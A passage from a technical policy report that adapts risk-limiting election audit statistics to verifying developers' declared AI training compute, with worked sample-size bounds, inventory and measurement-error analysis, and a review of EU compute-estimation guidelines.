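The value of k is rounded up to a whole number. For an α of 5%, k is again about 3/p*, but it is now the number of batches instead of ballots.

The hand count of batches can miss an inaccurate list by chance, and a list that passes can still contain errors. The auditors must therefore divide both the risk limit and the margin between checking the list and checking the votes. For example, if a comparison audit has a risk limit of 5%, the auditors could allow a 2% risk for the list and 3% for the votes. The chance that at least one check fails is no more than the sum of these two risks, so the overall limit is still 5%.

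They could also set p* at 15%. Each inaccurate batch may hold up to 10% more ballots than its declared size, so at most 1.5% of ballots could be missing, ignoring the very small errors allowed in the other batches. This uses up half the margin. The formula gives ln(50)/0.15, or 27 batches. The ballot sample then has to rule out an error of 1.5% with a 3% risk, which requires 466 clean draws, compared with 199 if the manifest were known to be exact.

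Direct ballot selection needs a third share of the risk and the margin to cover the possibility that several ballots carry the same identifier. In an extreme case, all ballots with the same votes could have the same identifier and lead to the same correct record. All the other records could then contain invented votes that checking ballots would not reveal. The auditors therefore also look for repeated identifiers in their sample. The sample size this check requires grows with the square root of the number of ballots cast. Ordinary comparison audits do not need this check because they start from the records.

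Honest mistakes can make the audit inconclusive even when they are harmless. Bañuelos and Stark mention that a few ballots from one precinct sometimes end up with those of another, which makes the figures for both precincts wrong. If such mistakes affected batches with 1% of the ballots, a sample of 23 batches would include at least one affected batch about a fifth of the time, and the audit would then be inconclusive. Fuller and colleagues note that other statistical tests could allow for a few mismatches, but they do not develop one.

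### The modelled saving in California

Fuller and colleagues estimated the effect of the test for elections of several sizes. The largest was modelled on California, where voters cast about 16.1 million ballots in 2024. For a comparison audit at a 3% margin, officials would check the manifest by counting about 21,000 ballots (about 23 batches, at the assumed average of 900 ballots per batch) instead of all 16 million. But the audit sample would rise from 263 ballots to 836.

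Sampling extra ballots is worthwhile because checking a manifest in full takes so long. Assuming a person can set up and count 1,158 ballots an hour, a full count takes almost 14,000 hours. With the new test, the whole audit takes about 32 hours, including about 10 for the 573 extra ballots, which is shorter than a full count by a factor of 438.

Smaller margins require more work at both stages:

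| Margin | Sample with an exact manifest | Ballots counted to check the manifest | Sample after the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 263 | 21,000 | 836 |
| 2% | 395 | 34,000 | 1,352 |
| 1% | 1,020 | 73,000 | 3,496 |
| 0.5% | 2,537 | 216,000 | 9,221 |

Even at a 0.5% margin, the modelled audit is 41 times faster than one with a full manifest count. The list can also be much less accurate. If the margin is 3% and the list is accurate only to within about 22%, officials would count 76,000 ballots and examine a sample of 1,469. The speedup is smaller for other kinds of audit. At a 3% margin, it is a factor of 27 for ballot polling and 10 for direct selection.

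The factor of 438 probably overstates the total saving. It is based on 32 hours of work, about 18 to count 21,000 ballots at the assumed speed and about 14 to retrieve and read 836 ballots, with no time for weighing or measuring the batches. California would have about 18,000 batches of 900 ballots, and weighing them at one minute each would add 300 hours and reduce the saving to a factor of about 42. That is still a large saving, and some offices may already have suitable figures from their normal procedures.

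### How accurate the list has to be

For a comparison audit, the list does not have to be accurate in every detail. Auditors can misjudge the size of individual batches, and the list can contain ballots that do not exist, as long as the auditors count every ballot they cannot find in the worst way. The remaining danger is a ballot that exists and is not on the list. Each one can reduce the true lead by one vote, so a sample can confirm the winner only if

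trusted upper limit − number of ballots on the list < reported lead

The upper limit must come from evidence that does not depend on the list or on the machines under audit. If that evidence shows that there are no more ballots than records, the left-hand side is zero, and Fuller and colleagues find that a comparison audit needs no further check of the manifest. At a 3% margin in California, the sample would stay at 263 ballots and nobody would have to count a batch.

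If the upper limit on the number of ballots cast is higher than the number listed, the unlisted ballots could cancel part of the lead, and the auditors must use the sample to test the rest. In the example with 100,000 listed ballots, a lead of 1,000 votes and a 5% risk limit, the auditors need 598 clean draws if the upper limit is also 100,000. If the upper limit is 100,400, the unlisted ballots could cancel 400 votes of the lead, and the auditors need 998 clean draws to test the other 600. At 100,900, they need 5,990. Once the upper limit reaches 101,000, the unlisted ballots alone could produce a tie, and no sample from the list can confirm the winner.

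## The same guarantee stated for training compute

An auditor of training compute could run the same calculation on chip-hours (one chip working for one hour) instead of ballots. The derivation below is this report's own and holds only under its stated assumptions. If the declared total is 20% below the threshold, a few dozen checks could be enough. The audit would also need an almost complete inventory and checks that can detect a modest error, which are harder to achieve.

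### From ballots to chip-hours

| Election | Training compute | How close the match is |
|---|---|---|
| Ballot | One chip's work in one hour | Close: each has a known maximum effect |
| Machine record of a ballot | Declared use of that chip-hour | Close, if the developer logs its work in that detail |
| Reported lead | Threshold minus declared total | Close |
| Upper limit on ballots cast | Ceiling on what the hardware could have performed | Close in form, harder to establish |
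| Ballot manifest | Inventory | Weak: a missing chip changes the total |
| Paper ballots | Telemetry and stored job records | Weak: the developer produces much of the evidence |
| Full hand count | Running every job again | Very weak: it could cost as much as the training |

One ballot can shift the lead by at most two votes, and one chip-hour can add at most the chip's peak rate times 3,600 seconds. A large error therefore has to involve many units, and a random sample is likely to include some of them.

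The auditor has to sample from all the chip-hours in the inventory, including those the developer says it spent on other work or left idle. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives the example of a developer that declares 80% of a data centre's compute as inference (running finished models) when the whole facility is working on one large training run. An auditor who sampled only the declared training records could find no errors in them and still miss 80% of the run.

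In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) distinguish between undeclared uses of known data centres and hidden data centres. A sample drawn from all listed chip-hours can reveal an undeclared use, but not a hidden data centre.

Training compute has no good counterpart to paper ballots. A chip's work may leave no trace unless something records it at the time. The developer's own software usually makes that record, and election auditors reject that kind of evidence.

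Cryptography can at least stop a developer from rewriting its records later. In *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), a company that trains a model for a client seals its records before the auditor draws a sample, much as election officials publish their tallies before the draw. The seal shows that the records have not changed since, but Xia and colleagues point out that it does not show that the computation took place. The auditor tests that by rerunning selected training steps from saved states of the model. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) also proposes random sampling from records committed in advance. In MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, devices that tap the network would capture the evidence.

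Telemetry can be more independent of the developer, but it reveals less about what the chips were doing. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested power readings on Nvidia A100 chips against an adversary. The readings alone did not rule out hidden computation equal to at least 41% of the machine's declared capacity.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes the closest thing to a paper ballot. Each chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that signs statements about the chip's work. Statements from many chips could be combined into a verified claim that a model used less than a given number of FLOP. This might make sampling unnecessary. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but several technical problems remain. *Hardware-Level Governance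 of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the mechanisms best suited to verifying a treaty mostly need more research or are speculative.

The full hand count is the part of an election audit that carries over least well to training compute. The equivalent would be rerunning the whole training job, which Shavit (2023) rules out in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* because it would take as much compute as the original.

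### Why an omission is more serious

An election audit tests which candidate received more votes, not how many ballots there are. Auditors use the list of ballots to sample fairly. If officials lost 5% of the ballots at random, the missing ballots would split between the candidates in roughly the same way as the rest, and the winner would almost certainly be the same. Auditors have to limit the number of unlisted ballots because someone might have chosen which ones to leave out.

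A compute declaration is a claim about a sum of chip-hours. No chip-hour counts as a negative amount, so omissions cannot cancel each other out. If a developer leaves out 5% of its training, the declared total being tested is 5% too low, regardless of who caused the omission or why.

The election literature does contain one test of a total. When Fuller and colleagues check a manifest by counting a sample of batches, the result includes a limit on the true number of ballots:

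true total ≤ declared total × (1 + (1 − p)δ + pΔ)

Here δ is the error the auditors tolerate in each batch, p is the share of declared ballots in batches that exceed the tolerance, and Δ is the most by which any batch could be wrong. A larger sample lets the auditors rule out smaller values of p but does not reduce δ, so the true total could still exceed the declared one by the tolerance, however many batches they count. This matters little for ballots, because people can count a batch almost exactly, but it matters much more for chips, whose work is harder to measure.

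Fuller and colleagues draw batches in proportion to their declared size. The one change the method needs for compute is that auditors have to draw chip-hours by capacity instead. If they drew chip-hours in proportion to the training declared in them, they would never draw one with no declared training, so they would miss an undeclared run, which consists entirely of such chip-hours.

### Deriving the bound

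Let T be the threshold, D the declared total and C the ceiling, which is the most compute that all the chips in the inventory could have performed in the period. C is divided into N units, such as chip-hours on identical chips, each with a capacity of C/N.

Suppose that the declaration is wrong and the true total is T or more. Suppose also, for now, that all the training took place on listed chips. The understatements must add up to at least T − D. No unit can hide more than its capacity, so the number of understated units is at least

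(T − D) / (C/N)

Dividing by N gives their share of all units:

p ≥ (T − D) / C

If the developer overstated some units, the understatements in the others would have to be larger still, so the inequality continues to hold.

Chips outside the inventory may also have contributed to the model. Let U be the most that they could have added. The listed units then need to hide only T − D − U. The check itself may also miss an understated unit, so let s be the chance that it detects one. Each random draw exposes a false declaration with a probability of at least s(T − D − U)/C, and the probability that n draws all come back clean is at most

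(1 − s(T − D − U)/C)^n

If the inventory is complete, U is zero and the miss probability is at most

(1 − s(T − D)/C)^n

The auditors choose n so that this is no higher than the risk limit. For a limit of 5% and a small share, n is about 3C / (s(T − D)).

The bound depends on the following assumptions:

- No unit could have performed more than C/N operations. If the chips run faster with a less precise number format, the ceiling has to use the faster rate.
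- The inventory covers every chip and every hour that could have contributed to the model, except for an amount no larger than U.
- The developer fixes its records before the draw, and every unit has the same chance of selection on each draw.
- The check detects any understated unit with a probability of at least s, whatever happened on the other draws. If some understatements are harder to detect than others, s is the figure for the hardest.
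- The check can establish how much of a unit's work went into the model in question. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* warns that a developer could describe parts of one large run as several unrelated runs.
- The auditors count operations in the same way as the rule that sets the threshold.
- A missing record counts as an understated unit, just as Bañuelos and Stark assume the worst about a ballot they cannot find. The auditors accept the declaration only if every draw is clean.

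Shavit has already applied parts of this reasoning to AI, calculating how many chips an inspector must examine to find at least one that took part in a prohibited training run. The calculation starts from the smallest number of chips that could complete such a run in the time available, assuming they work at full speed. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model in its memory. At one snapshot every ten days on average, a chip has a 95% chance of saving at least one in a month. This probability corresponds to s.

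For an owner of 100,000 chips and a limit of 1.27×10^26 FLOP, Shavit finds that 60 inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching a violation within 30 days after it ends. But the guarantee covers only runs that reach at least twice the limit, because a snapshot taken before a run passes the limit does not show a violation. The method also does not use a declared total. It is designed to detect a whole prohibited run, whereas an audit of a declaration may have to detect only the last fifth of one.

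*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) applies a bound of the same form to the records of a single training run. A verifier reruns randomly chosen segments of the training. If a scientist fabricated 10% of the segments, 29 draws would miss every fabricated segment less than 5% of the time. Detection rates in the experiments roughly matched the formula, which is some evidence that it works in practice when the check is reliable. However, the models had only 100,000 to 500,000 parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), and the draws covered only the submitted run.

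The formula allows auditors to draw the same unit twice. Xia and colleagues give the exact probability for draws that never repeat, which is slightly higher. With 200 training steps, 10 of them false, and 10 draws, the chance of drawing at least one false step is 40.9% without repeats and 40.1% with them. Among millions of chip-hours, the difference is negligible.

### An example with 40,000 chips

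Suppose a developer declares 8×10^25 FLOP for a model, against a threshold of 10^26. Its inventory lists 40,000 chips, each with a peak of 9.89×10^14 FLOP per second, which is about the 16-bit peak of an Nvidia H100. The developer had them for 90 days, or 86.4 million chip-hours. The ceiling is

C = 40,000 × 9.89×10^14 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 3.08×10^26 FLOP

This is well above the threshold. Even at a realistic 40% utilisation, the cluster could perform about 1.23×10^26 operations in 90 days, which is still above the threshold. The hardware alone therefore cannot show that the model is exempt. The developer's case depends on its claim that the chips spent about a third of their time on other work.

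The decision margin is 2×10^25 FLOP, so if the declaration is wrong, the share of understated chip-hours is at least

2×10^25 / 3.08×10^26 ≈ 6.5%

With a perfect check and a complete inventory, 45 clean draws bring the risk below 5%, because 0.935^45 is about 0.049. If the check detects only half of the understated chip-hours it examines, s is 0.5 and the auditors need 91 clean draws.

Sampling takes far less work here than compute accounting, which Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. In compute accounting, a data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, verifiers confirm the entries, and the operator then shows that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation. To reach certainty in this example, verifiers would have to confirm all but 6.5% of the capacity, or about 80.8 million chip-hours. Financial auditors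 face the same choice. *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (2023) notes that an auditor who wants no uncertainty should check the largest transactions first and stop when the rest are too small to matter.

The auditors could reduce the sample further by concentrating on the chip-hours with the most room for hidden work. If the developer declares that a chip-hour spent 30% of its capacity on the model, at most 70% could have gone to hidden work. *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009) describes drawing each unit with a probability proportional to its largest possible error, which is common in financial auditing. Here, the method replaces C in the formula with C − D, which raises the share to 8.8% and reduces the sample to 33. A chip-hour with no declared training has the most room for hidden training, so the declared value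 would be the wrong measure of the largest possible error, although financial auditors often use an account's reported value that way.

The calculation also assumes that the excess is hidden in as few chip-hours as possible, with every understated chip-hour running at peak speed. Real chips run slower than that. At 40% utilisation, the same excess would take up at least 16% of the chip-hours, and 45 draws would almost certainly include an understated chip-hour. If auditors could establish a lower maximum speed from what the chips can achieve in practice, they could use a smaller sample.

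Honest developers would sometimes fail this test. If 1% of chip-hours had incomplete or confused records for innocent reasons, 45 draws would include at least one of them 36% of the time. A practical test would therefore have to allow a few bad draws, as election audits do.

Chips missing from the inventory are a bigger problem. One unlisted chip running at peak for 90 days adds about 7.7×10^21 FLOP. With up to 1,000 unlisted chips, the auditors need 74 clean draws instead of 45, and with up to 2,500 they need 1,190. About 2,600 unlisted chips would use up the whole decision margin, and no sample from the inventory could then support the declaration. If the auditors could show that unlisted chips ran at no more than 40% utilisation, it would take about 6,500 to use up the margin.

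The 2,600 chips are 6.5% of the inventory, which is also the share that the sample has to detect. Both shares shrink as the developer grows. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in 2025 was the equivalent of 1.7 million H100 chips. If auditors had to cover all of them for a year, because they could not rule out that any had contributed to the model, the same decision margin would be only 0.04% of the ceiling. The auditors would need about 7,900 clean draws, which may be manageable. But about 640 unlisted chips running at peak would void the guarantee, so the inventory would have to be more than 99.96% complete.

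### Errors spread across every record

A perfect inventory does not help if the check cannot detect the error. The calculation so far covers concentrated understatement, where some chip-hours contain a great deal of undeclared training and the difficulty is finding one of them. A developer could also understate every training record by a modest amount, deliberately or by mistake.

Suppose the developer lists all its training hours correctly but records 32% utilisation for each when the chips achieved 40%. The declared total is then 8×10^25, while the true total is 10^26, which is 25% higher and reaches the threshold. At 40% utilisation the run takes up about 81% of the chip-hours, so a sample of 45 would include about 37 understated ones. A check that accepts any record within 25% of the measured value would pass them all. A sample of 45,000 would pass too, because s is zero for this kind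 of error.

The bound can allow for tolerance. Let τ be the largest understatement that the check accepts, as a fraction of the declared amount. Understatements small enough to pass can add up to τD at most. The rest of the excess must be in units that the check can catch, so the miss probability is at most

(1 − s(T − (1 + τ)D − U)/C)^n

For the 40,000-chip example with a complete inventory and s equal to 1 for every error beyond the tolerance, the required sample grows as follows:

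| Tolerated error per record | Clean draws for 5% risk |
|---|---|
| 0% | 45 |
| 10% | 76 |
| 20% | 229 |
| 24% | 1,151 |
| 25% | No number is enough |

Auditors could get more from the same measurements by averaging them. Suppose each measurement is typically off by 25%, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. The average of 37 would typically be off by only about 4%, so a consistent shortfall of 25% would stand out. But averaging does not remove an error that all the measurements share. For example, if the auditors converted chip-hours into FLOP with the developer's own figure of 32% utilisation, every result would agree with the false records.

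European rules already allow a larger error than this example can. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that the European Commission's guidelines require estimates of training compute to be accurate within 30%. If auditors accepted the same error in each record, they could not confirm that the true total was below a threshold of 10^26 FLOP when the declared total was above about 7.7×10^25.

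### How the margin sets the required accuracy

The closer a declaration is to the threshold, the more accurate everything it is based on has to be. The table shows the bound for the same 40,000 chips and 90 days. The last two columns each give the error that would use up the whole decision margin by itself.

| Declared total (FLOP) | Clean draws for 5% risk | Unlisted chips at peak | Uniform error in training records |
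|---|---|---|---|
| 5×10^25 | 17 | 6,500 | 100% |
| 8×10^25 | 45 | 2,600 | 25% |
| 9×10^25 | 91 | 1,300 | 11% |
| 9.9×10^25 | 921 | 130 | 1% |

The errors count against the same margin. If a developer declares 8×10^25 FLOP, 1,300 unlisted chips use up half of that margin and a tolerance of 12.5% uses up the other half. Neither alone would void the guarantee, but together they leave no margin to test by sampling.

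A developer gains nothing by declaring a lower total to get a smaller sample. If the true total is at the threshold, declaring 5×10^25 FLOP reduces the sample from 45 draws to 17, but the developer then has to hide 5×10^25 FLOP instead of 2×10^25. At least 16% of the chip-hours would be understated, and the risk would still be no more than 5%.

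## How accurately a developer can state its training compute

An honest developer can also understate its total by mistake, which uses up the decision margin just as a deliberate understatement would. The total depends on the calculation method, the quality of the records and which operations the developer counts. The choice of operations alone can change the total by a third or more, which is larger than the 30% error that the European Commission accepts in an estimate.

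### Two ways to calculate a total

The hardware method starts from the chips:

training compute = chips × seconds of use × peak rate × utilisation

The other method starts from the model and its data:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Developers divide text into tokens, short pieces that are often parts of words. The European Commission (2025) describes both methods in an annex to its guidelines for providers of general-purpose models and lets providers choose between them.

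The 6 comes from the two halves of a training step. In the forward pass, the model processes a token and makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter. The backward pass computes how to adjust the parameters, which takes about four more. Erben and colleagues explain that the formula suits dense models, which use every parameter for every token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so its developer should count only those.

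### One model counted both ways

For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, Erben and colleagues get 3.8×10^25 FLOP from the short formula. That corresponds to about 15.6 trillion tokens. A more detailed calculation gives 4.06×10^25 FLOP, about 7% more, mainly because it includes attention, the operations that relate each token to the others in a text. Attention takes more computation per token in longer texts, and about 5% of the training used very long ones.

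Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a 16-bit peak of about 9.89×10^14 FLOP per second. If they all ran for 80 days, they would have performed 1.12×10^26 operations at their peak rate. The hardware total is some fraction of that. Erben and colleagues give 20% to 60% as the usual range of utilisation for language models.

| Method | Assumption | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Model, short formula | 15.6 trillion tokens | 3.8×10^25 |
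| Model, detailed count | Includes attention | 4.06×10^25 |
| Hardware | 20% utilisation | 2.2×10^25 |
| Hardware | 40% utilisation | 4.5×10^25 |
| Hardware | 60% utilisation | 6.7×10^25 |

An outsider who had to guess the utilisation could be wrong by a factor of three. Meta would know it much more precisely, but how it knew would matter to an auditor. Developers often calculate utilisation from the speed of training:

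utilisation = (tokens per second × 6 × parameters) / (chips × peak rate)

If a developer puts this figure into the hardware formula, the chips and the peak rate cancel, leaving 6 × parameters × tokens again. The two methods then agree automatically, even if the chips also did a great deal of other work. The utilisation must be measured from the chips' activity for the hardware total to include all computation and so be the natural ceiling that Erben and colleagues consider it.

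In practice the two methods often disagree. Erben and colleagues compared them for 23 models whose developers had disclosed enough information, and found that they differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. One of the European Commission's examples suggests a much larger gap. It concerns an unnamed language model with 1 billion parameters, whose developer used H100 chips for a total of 370,000 hours. The Commission assumes 50% utilisation and arrives at 6.5×10^23 FLOP. The model formula gives the same total only if the developer used about 108 trillion tokens, three times as many as for any other model in the annex. More likely, utilisation was far below 50%, or the chips did work that the formula leaves out.

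Erben and colleagues suggest that developers report an average of the two results. They recommend the geometric mean in one chapter and the harmonic mean in an annex, and the choice could decide whether a model near a threshold counts as above it. If the methods give 8.5×10^24 and 1.19×10^25, the geometric mean is 1.006×10^25, just above the EU's threshold of 10^25, and the harmonic mean is 9.92×10^24, just below it. An average also hides why the results differ, which an auditor needs to know.

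### Which operations to count

Two developers could measure identical runs perfectly and still declare different totals if they count different operations. The European Commission uses two definitions of training compute. Providers should count all the compute that contributed to a model's capabilities when deciding whether it poses systemic risk. For models without systemic risk, training compute means only the operations that contribute directly to updating the parameters. A low total in a developer's technical documentation may therefore use the narrower definition, in which case an auditor would have to add the missing operations before comparing it with the systemic-risk threshold.

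The Commission and Erben and colleagues agree on some rules. They disagree mainly about synthetic data, which an AI model generates for use in training, and about models that developers build from existing ones. Both also cover distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of another model, the teacher.

| Use of compute | European Commission | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
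| Generating synthetic data that is not public | Counted, including discarded samples | Left out if other models could reuse the data |
| Failed experiments | Left out | Left out |
| Training the teacher for distillation | Left out | Left out |
| Training models that are later merged | Counted | Counted, with any shared base model included once |
| Training models that become parts of a larger one | Counted for every part | Counted for the largest part only |
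| Operations in less precise number formats | Counted in full | Counted in full |

How a rule counts synthetic data can determine whether a model crosses the threshold. Suppose a developer uses 9×10^24 FLOP to update the parameters and 2×10^24 to generate private training data, of which it keeps one sample in ten. Under the Commission's rule the total is 1.1×10^25, because all the samples count. Counting only the samples it kept would give 9.2×10^24, and the rule that Erben and colleagues prefer would give 9×10^24. They acknowledge that the AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities to count, so a developer in the EU would be unwise to leave it out.

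The gap is even wider for combined models. If a developer joins ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into one mixture-of-experts model, Erben and colleagues would count 10^25 FLOP for the result, while the Commission's rule gives 10^26. Erben and colleagues accept that a developer could exploit their rule to make a total look smaller.

Distillation can give a capable model a low compute total under either set of rules. If a developer trains a teacher with 5×10^25 FLOP and a student with 5×10^24, the student's total does not include the teacher's training. Erben and colleagues would still count the compute used to generate the teacher's outputs for the student. The Commission does not list that compute as exempt, so its general rule probably covers it too.

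The model formula can easily undercount reinforcement learning, in which a model produces attempts and learns from their scores. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes six. If a developer trains on one in ten generated tokens, each training token takes 26 operations per parameter (20 to generate ten tokens and 6 to train on one), but the formula counts only the 6. The imbalance was far greater in AlphaGo Zero, Google DeepMind's Go-playing system. Erben and colleagues report that it used about 5.4×10^13 FLOP to choose each move in its practice games and about 10^11 to learn from it. They would count both, because the games depended on the model's state at the time.

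### Work that the chips do and the total leaves out

A developer can follow the counting rules exactly and still declare less compute than its chips performed. The largest routine cause is recomputation. The forward pass produces intermediate results that the backward pass uses. Storing them takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and have the chips calculate them again. If the chips repeat the whole forward pass, they perform eight operations per parameter and token instead of six, a third more. The European Commission allows providers to leave these extra operations out of their count.

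Suppose an auditor finds that a cluster performed 1.5×10^25 operations during a run declared at 10^25. Full recomputation could account for 3.3×10^24 of the difference. The remaining 1.7×10^24 might be steps repeated after a fault, undeclared training, or tests of the model, which the Commission also exempts. In the compute accounting that Scher and Thiergart describe, the operator would have to explain enough of this remainder to rule out a violation. For each record, the auditor therefore needs the number of operations that the rules count, the number that the chips performed, and a reason for any gap.

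Hardware faults probably explain only a small part of such a gap. Chips failed about every three hours during the training of Llama 3, and Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that these failures reduced utilisation by about 1%.

Confusing number formats can cause a much larger mistake. The rules count an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one, but a chip's peak rate roughly doubles when the precision halves. If chips run at 40% of their 8-bit peak and the developer multiplies that percentage by the 16-bit peak, the calculated total is about half the true one. The mistake is harder to rule out when several jobs share a chip, because current tools cannot measure each job's utilisation separately. Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak rate of the least precise format in such cases. This may overstate the total, but that is safer than understating it when checking against a threshold.

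Erben and colleagues are less convincing on extremely low precision. BitNet, a design that uses one-bit numbers, replaces most multiplications with simpler operations, and they suggest that the factor of 6 in the model formula could fall to 0.16. They derive this figure from the energy each operation uses. Under the rules, every operation counts equally, so an energy saving alone does not justify declaring a smaller total.

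### How a regulator could check the calculation

Erben and colleagues recommend that regulators require a total from each method and treat a gap of more than a factor of ten as evidence that the developer had not complied. A developer could pass that test with totals of 8×10^24 and 7×10^25, so the test would miss almost any error that matters near a threshold. A tighter limit would be difficult to enforce, because honest estimates can differ by a factor of two. If auditors had to accept any difference up to that size, they could support only declarations below half the threshold.

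The comparison also relies on the developer's figures. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot detect fraudulent reporting, since a developer could supply false figures that agree with each other. They suggest that sources such as energy data, whistleblowers and the usage records that cloud companies keep for billing might expose a mismatch. Usage records mostly give an upper limit on the size of a run, and they are less independent when the developer and the cloud company are closely linked.

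A regulator could also estimate training compute from a model's test scores, because performance tends to improve with compute. Erben and colleagues propose this for spot checks on models that appear well below the threshold. Such an estimate could reveal that a declared total is too low by a large factor, but an understatement of 25% would be hard to distinguish from the effect of a better algorithm or better data.

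Their list of records for developers to keep is more directly useful to an auditor. It includes the cluster used for each phase of training, the duration, the measured utilisation, the model's architecture, and the calculation method and its assumptions. An auditor could use these records to repeat the arithmetic and find a wrong peak rate or a missing phase.

Erben and colleagues also suggest that regulators accept averages across a cluster instead of logs for every chip. With 100,000 chips, some hardware fails about every 30 minutes, and the complete logs would be unwieldy. Averages are enough to check a formula, but an auditor can't sample individual chip-hours from them. For a sampling audit, the developer would have to keep the detailed logs and seal them before the draw, but would need to hand over only those selected.

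### The 30% margin in the EU guidelines

The European Commission accepts any estimation method if the result is, "in the providers' best judgement", accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. It explains that precise estimates can be difficult, for example before training is complete. Providers should also document their method, assumptions and uncertainties.

Because the margin is a percentage of the reported figure, the true total can be up to 1.3 times the estimate. An estimate therefore places a model clearly below 10^25 FLOP only if it is less than

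10^25 / 1.3 ≈ 7.7×10^24

An estimate places the model clearly above the threshold only if it exceeds 10^25 / 0.7, or about 1.43×10^25. For any estimate in between, the true total could be on either side of the threshold.

| Reported estimate (FLOP) | True total if the estimate is within 30% | Position against 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| 7×10^24 | 4.9×10^24 to 9.1×10^24 | Below |
| 9×10^24 | 6.3×10^24 to 1.17×10^25 | Uncertain |
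| 1.2×10^25 | 8.4×10^24 to 1.56×10^25 | Uncertain |
| 1.5×10^25 | 1.05×10^25 to 1.95×10^25 | Above |

The guidelines give no probability that the true figure lies within the 30% margin, whereas a statistical margin of error usually comes with one, such as 95%. A provider only has to give its best judgement, so an auditor cannot treat 1.3 times the estimate as a proven upper limit. The average gap that Erben and colleagues found between the two methods is also larger than the margin. If the methods give 8×10^24 and 1.12×10^25, and the higher figure is right, a provider that reported the lower one would have a true figure 40% above its estimate.

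Erben and colleagues would also let developers leave out minor techniques that together take less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asked about them. This is a reasonable way to limit paperwork for models far from a threshold, but close to one, the omission could change which side the declared total falls on. For example, a developer that omitted 20% of a true total of 10^25 would declare 8×10^24. The Commission's annex has no such exemption.

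The guidelines are not legally binding, but the European Commission will base its enforcement on them. The 30% margin appears to be unchanged. The web page for the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives 18 July 2025 as the publication date and lists no revised version. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's summary of the Digital Omnibus, mentions no change to compute estimates. It gives two dates in 2026 for guidelines on general-purpose models, but its description of their contents matches the July 2025 version, so the dates are probably mistakes.

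Once a training run is over, a developer should be able to state its compute with an error below 30%. The developer then knows the number of tokens, the model's architecture and the hours of hardware use, and no longer has to predict utilisation. For Llama 3.1 405B, including attention changed the compute estimate by only about 7%. Regulators could keep the wide margin for forecasts and ask for a more accurate figure after training, which would leave an auditor more of the decision margin.

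### Random errors and shared errors

Errors in a developer's records behave like errors in an auditor's measurements: independent ones partly cancel, and shared ones do not. Suppose a declaration adds up k records of equal size, each typically wrong by 20%. If the errors are independent, the typical error in the total is

20% / √k

For 100 records this is 2%, and for 10,000 it is 0.2%. The combined error, measured in operations, still grows as records are added, but it grows in proportion to √k while the total grows in proportion to k.

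If every record is also 10% too low for the same reason, that part of the error grows as fast as the total and never shrinks as a percentage. For a random error σ in each record and a shared error b, the typical error in the total is

√(b² + σ²/k)

| Number of records | Random error of 20% only | With a shared error of 10% as well |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 22% |
| 100 | 2% | 10.2% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 10.0% |

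Faulty timers, or hours that staff assign to the wrong job, might produce random errors. But the most serious mistakes in a compute total tend to affect many records in the same way, because developers apply one utilisation figure, peak rate or counting rule to thousands of records. For example, a developer that counts each combined multiplication and addition as one operation halves the compute figure in every record. Forgotten jobs also push the total in one direction, since each one lowers it.

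Even independent errors cancel poorly if one record accounts for most of the total. The first and longest phase of training often uses most of a model's compute. If a single record for that phase makes up 80% of the total and is wrong by 20%, it changes the total by 16%, however many small jobs make up the rest. Dividing the phase into hourly records helps only if the developer measures each hour separately. If the developer spreads one estimate for the whole phase over the hours, every record repeats the same error.

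Auditors can correct a shared error once they know its size. In the earlier example of 40,000 chips and a declared total of 8×10^25 FLOP, suppose the developer used the short formula and its total should be 7% higher. The corrected total is 8.56×10^25, still below the threshold of 10^26, and the auditors need 63 clean draws instead of 45. If they know only that the true total could be up to 30% higher than declared, it could reach 1.04×10^26, which is over the threshold.

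## Independent measurements as an upper limit on total compute

A developer's records can add up correctly and still omit work that its chips performed. To find such work, auditors need to measure the hardware's total work independently of those records. They can then check how much of that total the declared jobs account for. This method is called compute accounting, and its value depends mainly on how accurately auditors can measure the total.

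### How compute accounting works

Auditors begin with a ceiling on the work that the listed chips could have done in the period. They then verify the declared uses, for example by rerunning parts of the jobs. These include serving customers and training other models as well as the model in question. Finally, they subtract:

remainder = ceiling − verified uses

The remainder is computation that nobody has explained. In the worst case, all of it went into the model, so the declaration is safe only if

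remainder < threshold − declared total

Any allowance for unlisted chips counts as part of the remainder.

In the earlier example, a developer with 40,000 chips declared 8×10^25 FLOP against a threshold of 10^26. At their peak rate, the chips could have performed 3.08×10^26 operations. After verifying the declared training, the auditors would still have to account for another 2.08×10^26 operations to bring the remainder down to the decision margin. Most of this is capacity that the chips probably never used, but the auditors would have to show that. If a measurement proved that the chips had performed no more than 1.23×10^26 operations, or 40% of their peak, the auditors would have only 2.3×10^25 left to account for, about a ninth as much.

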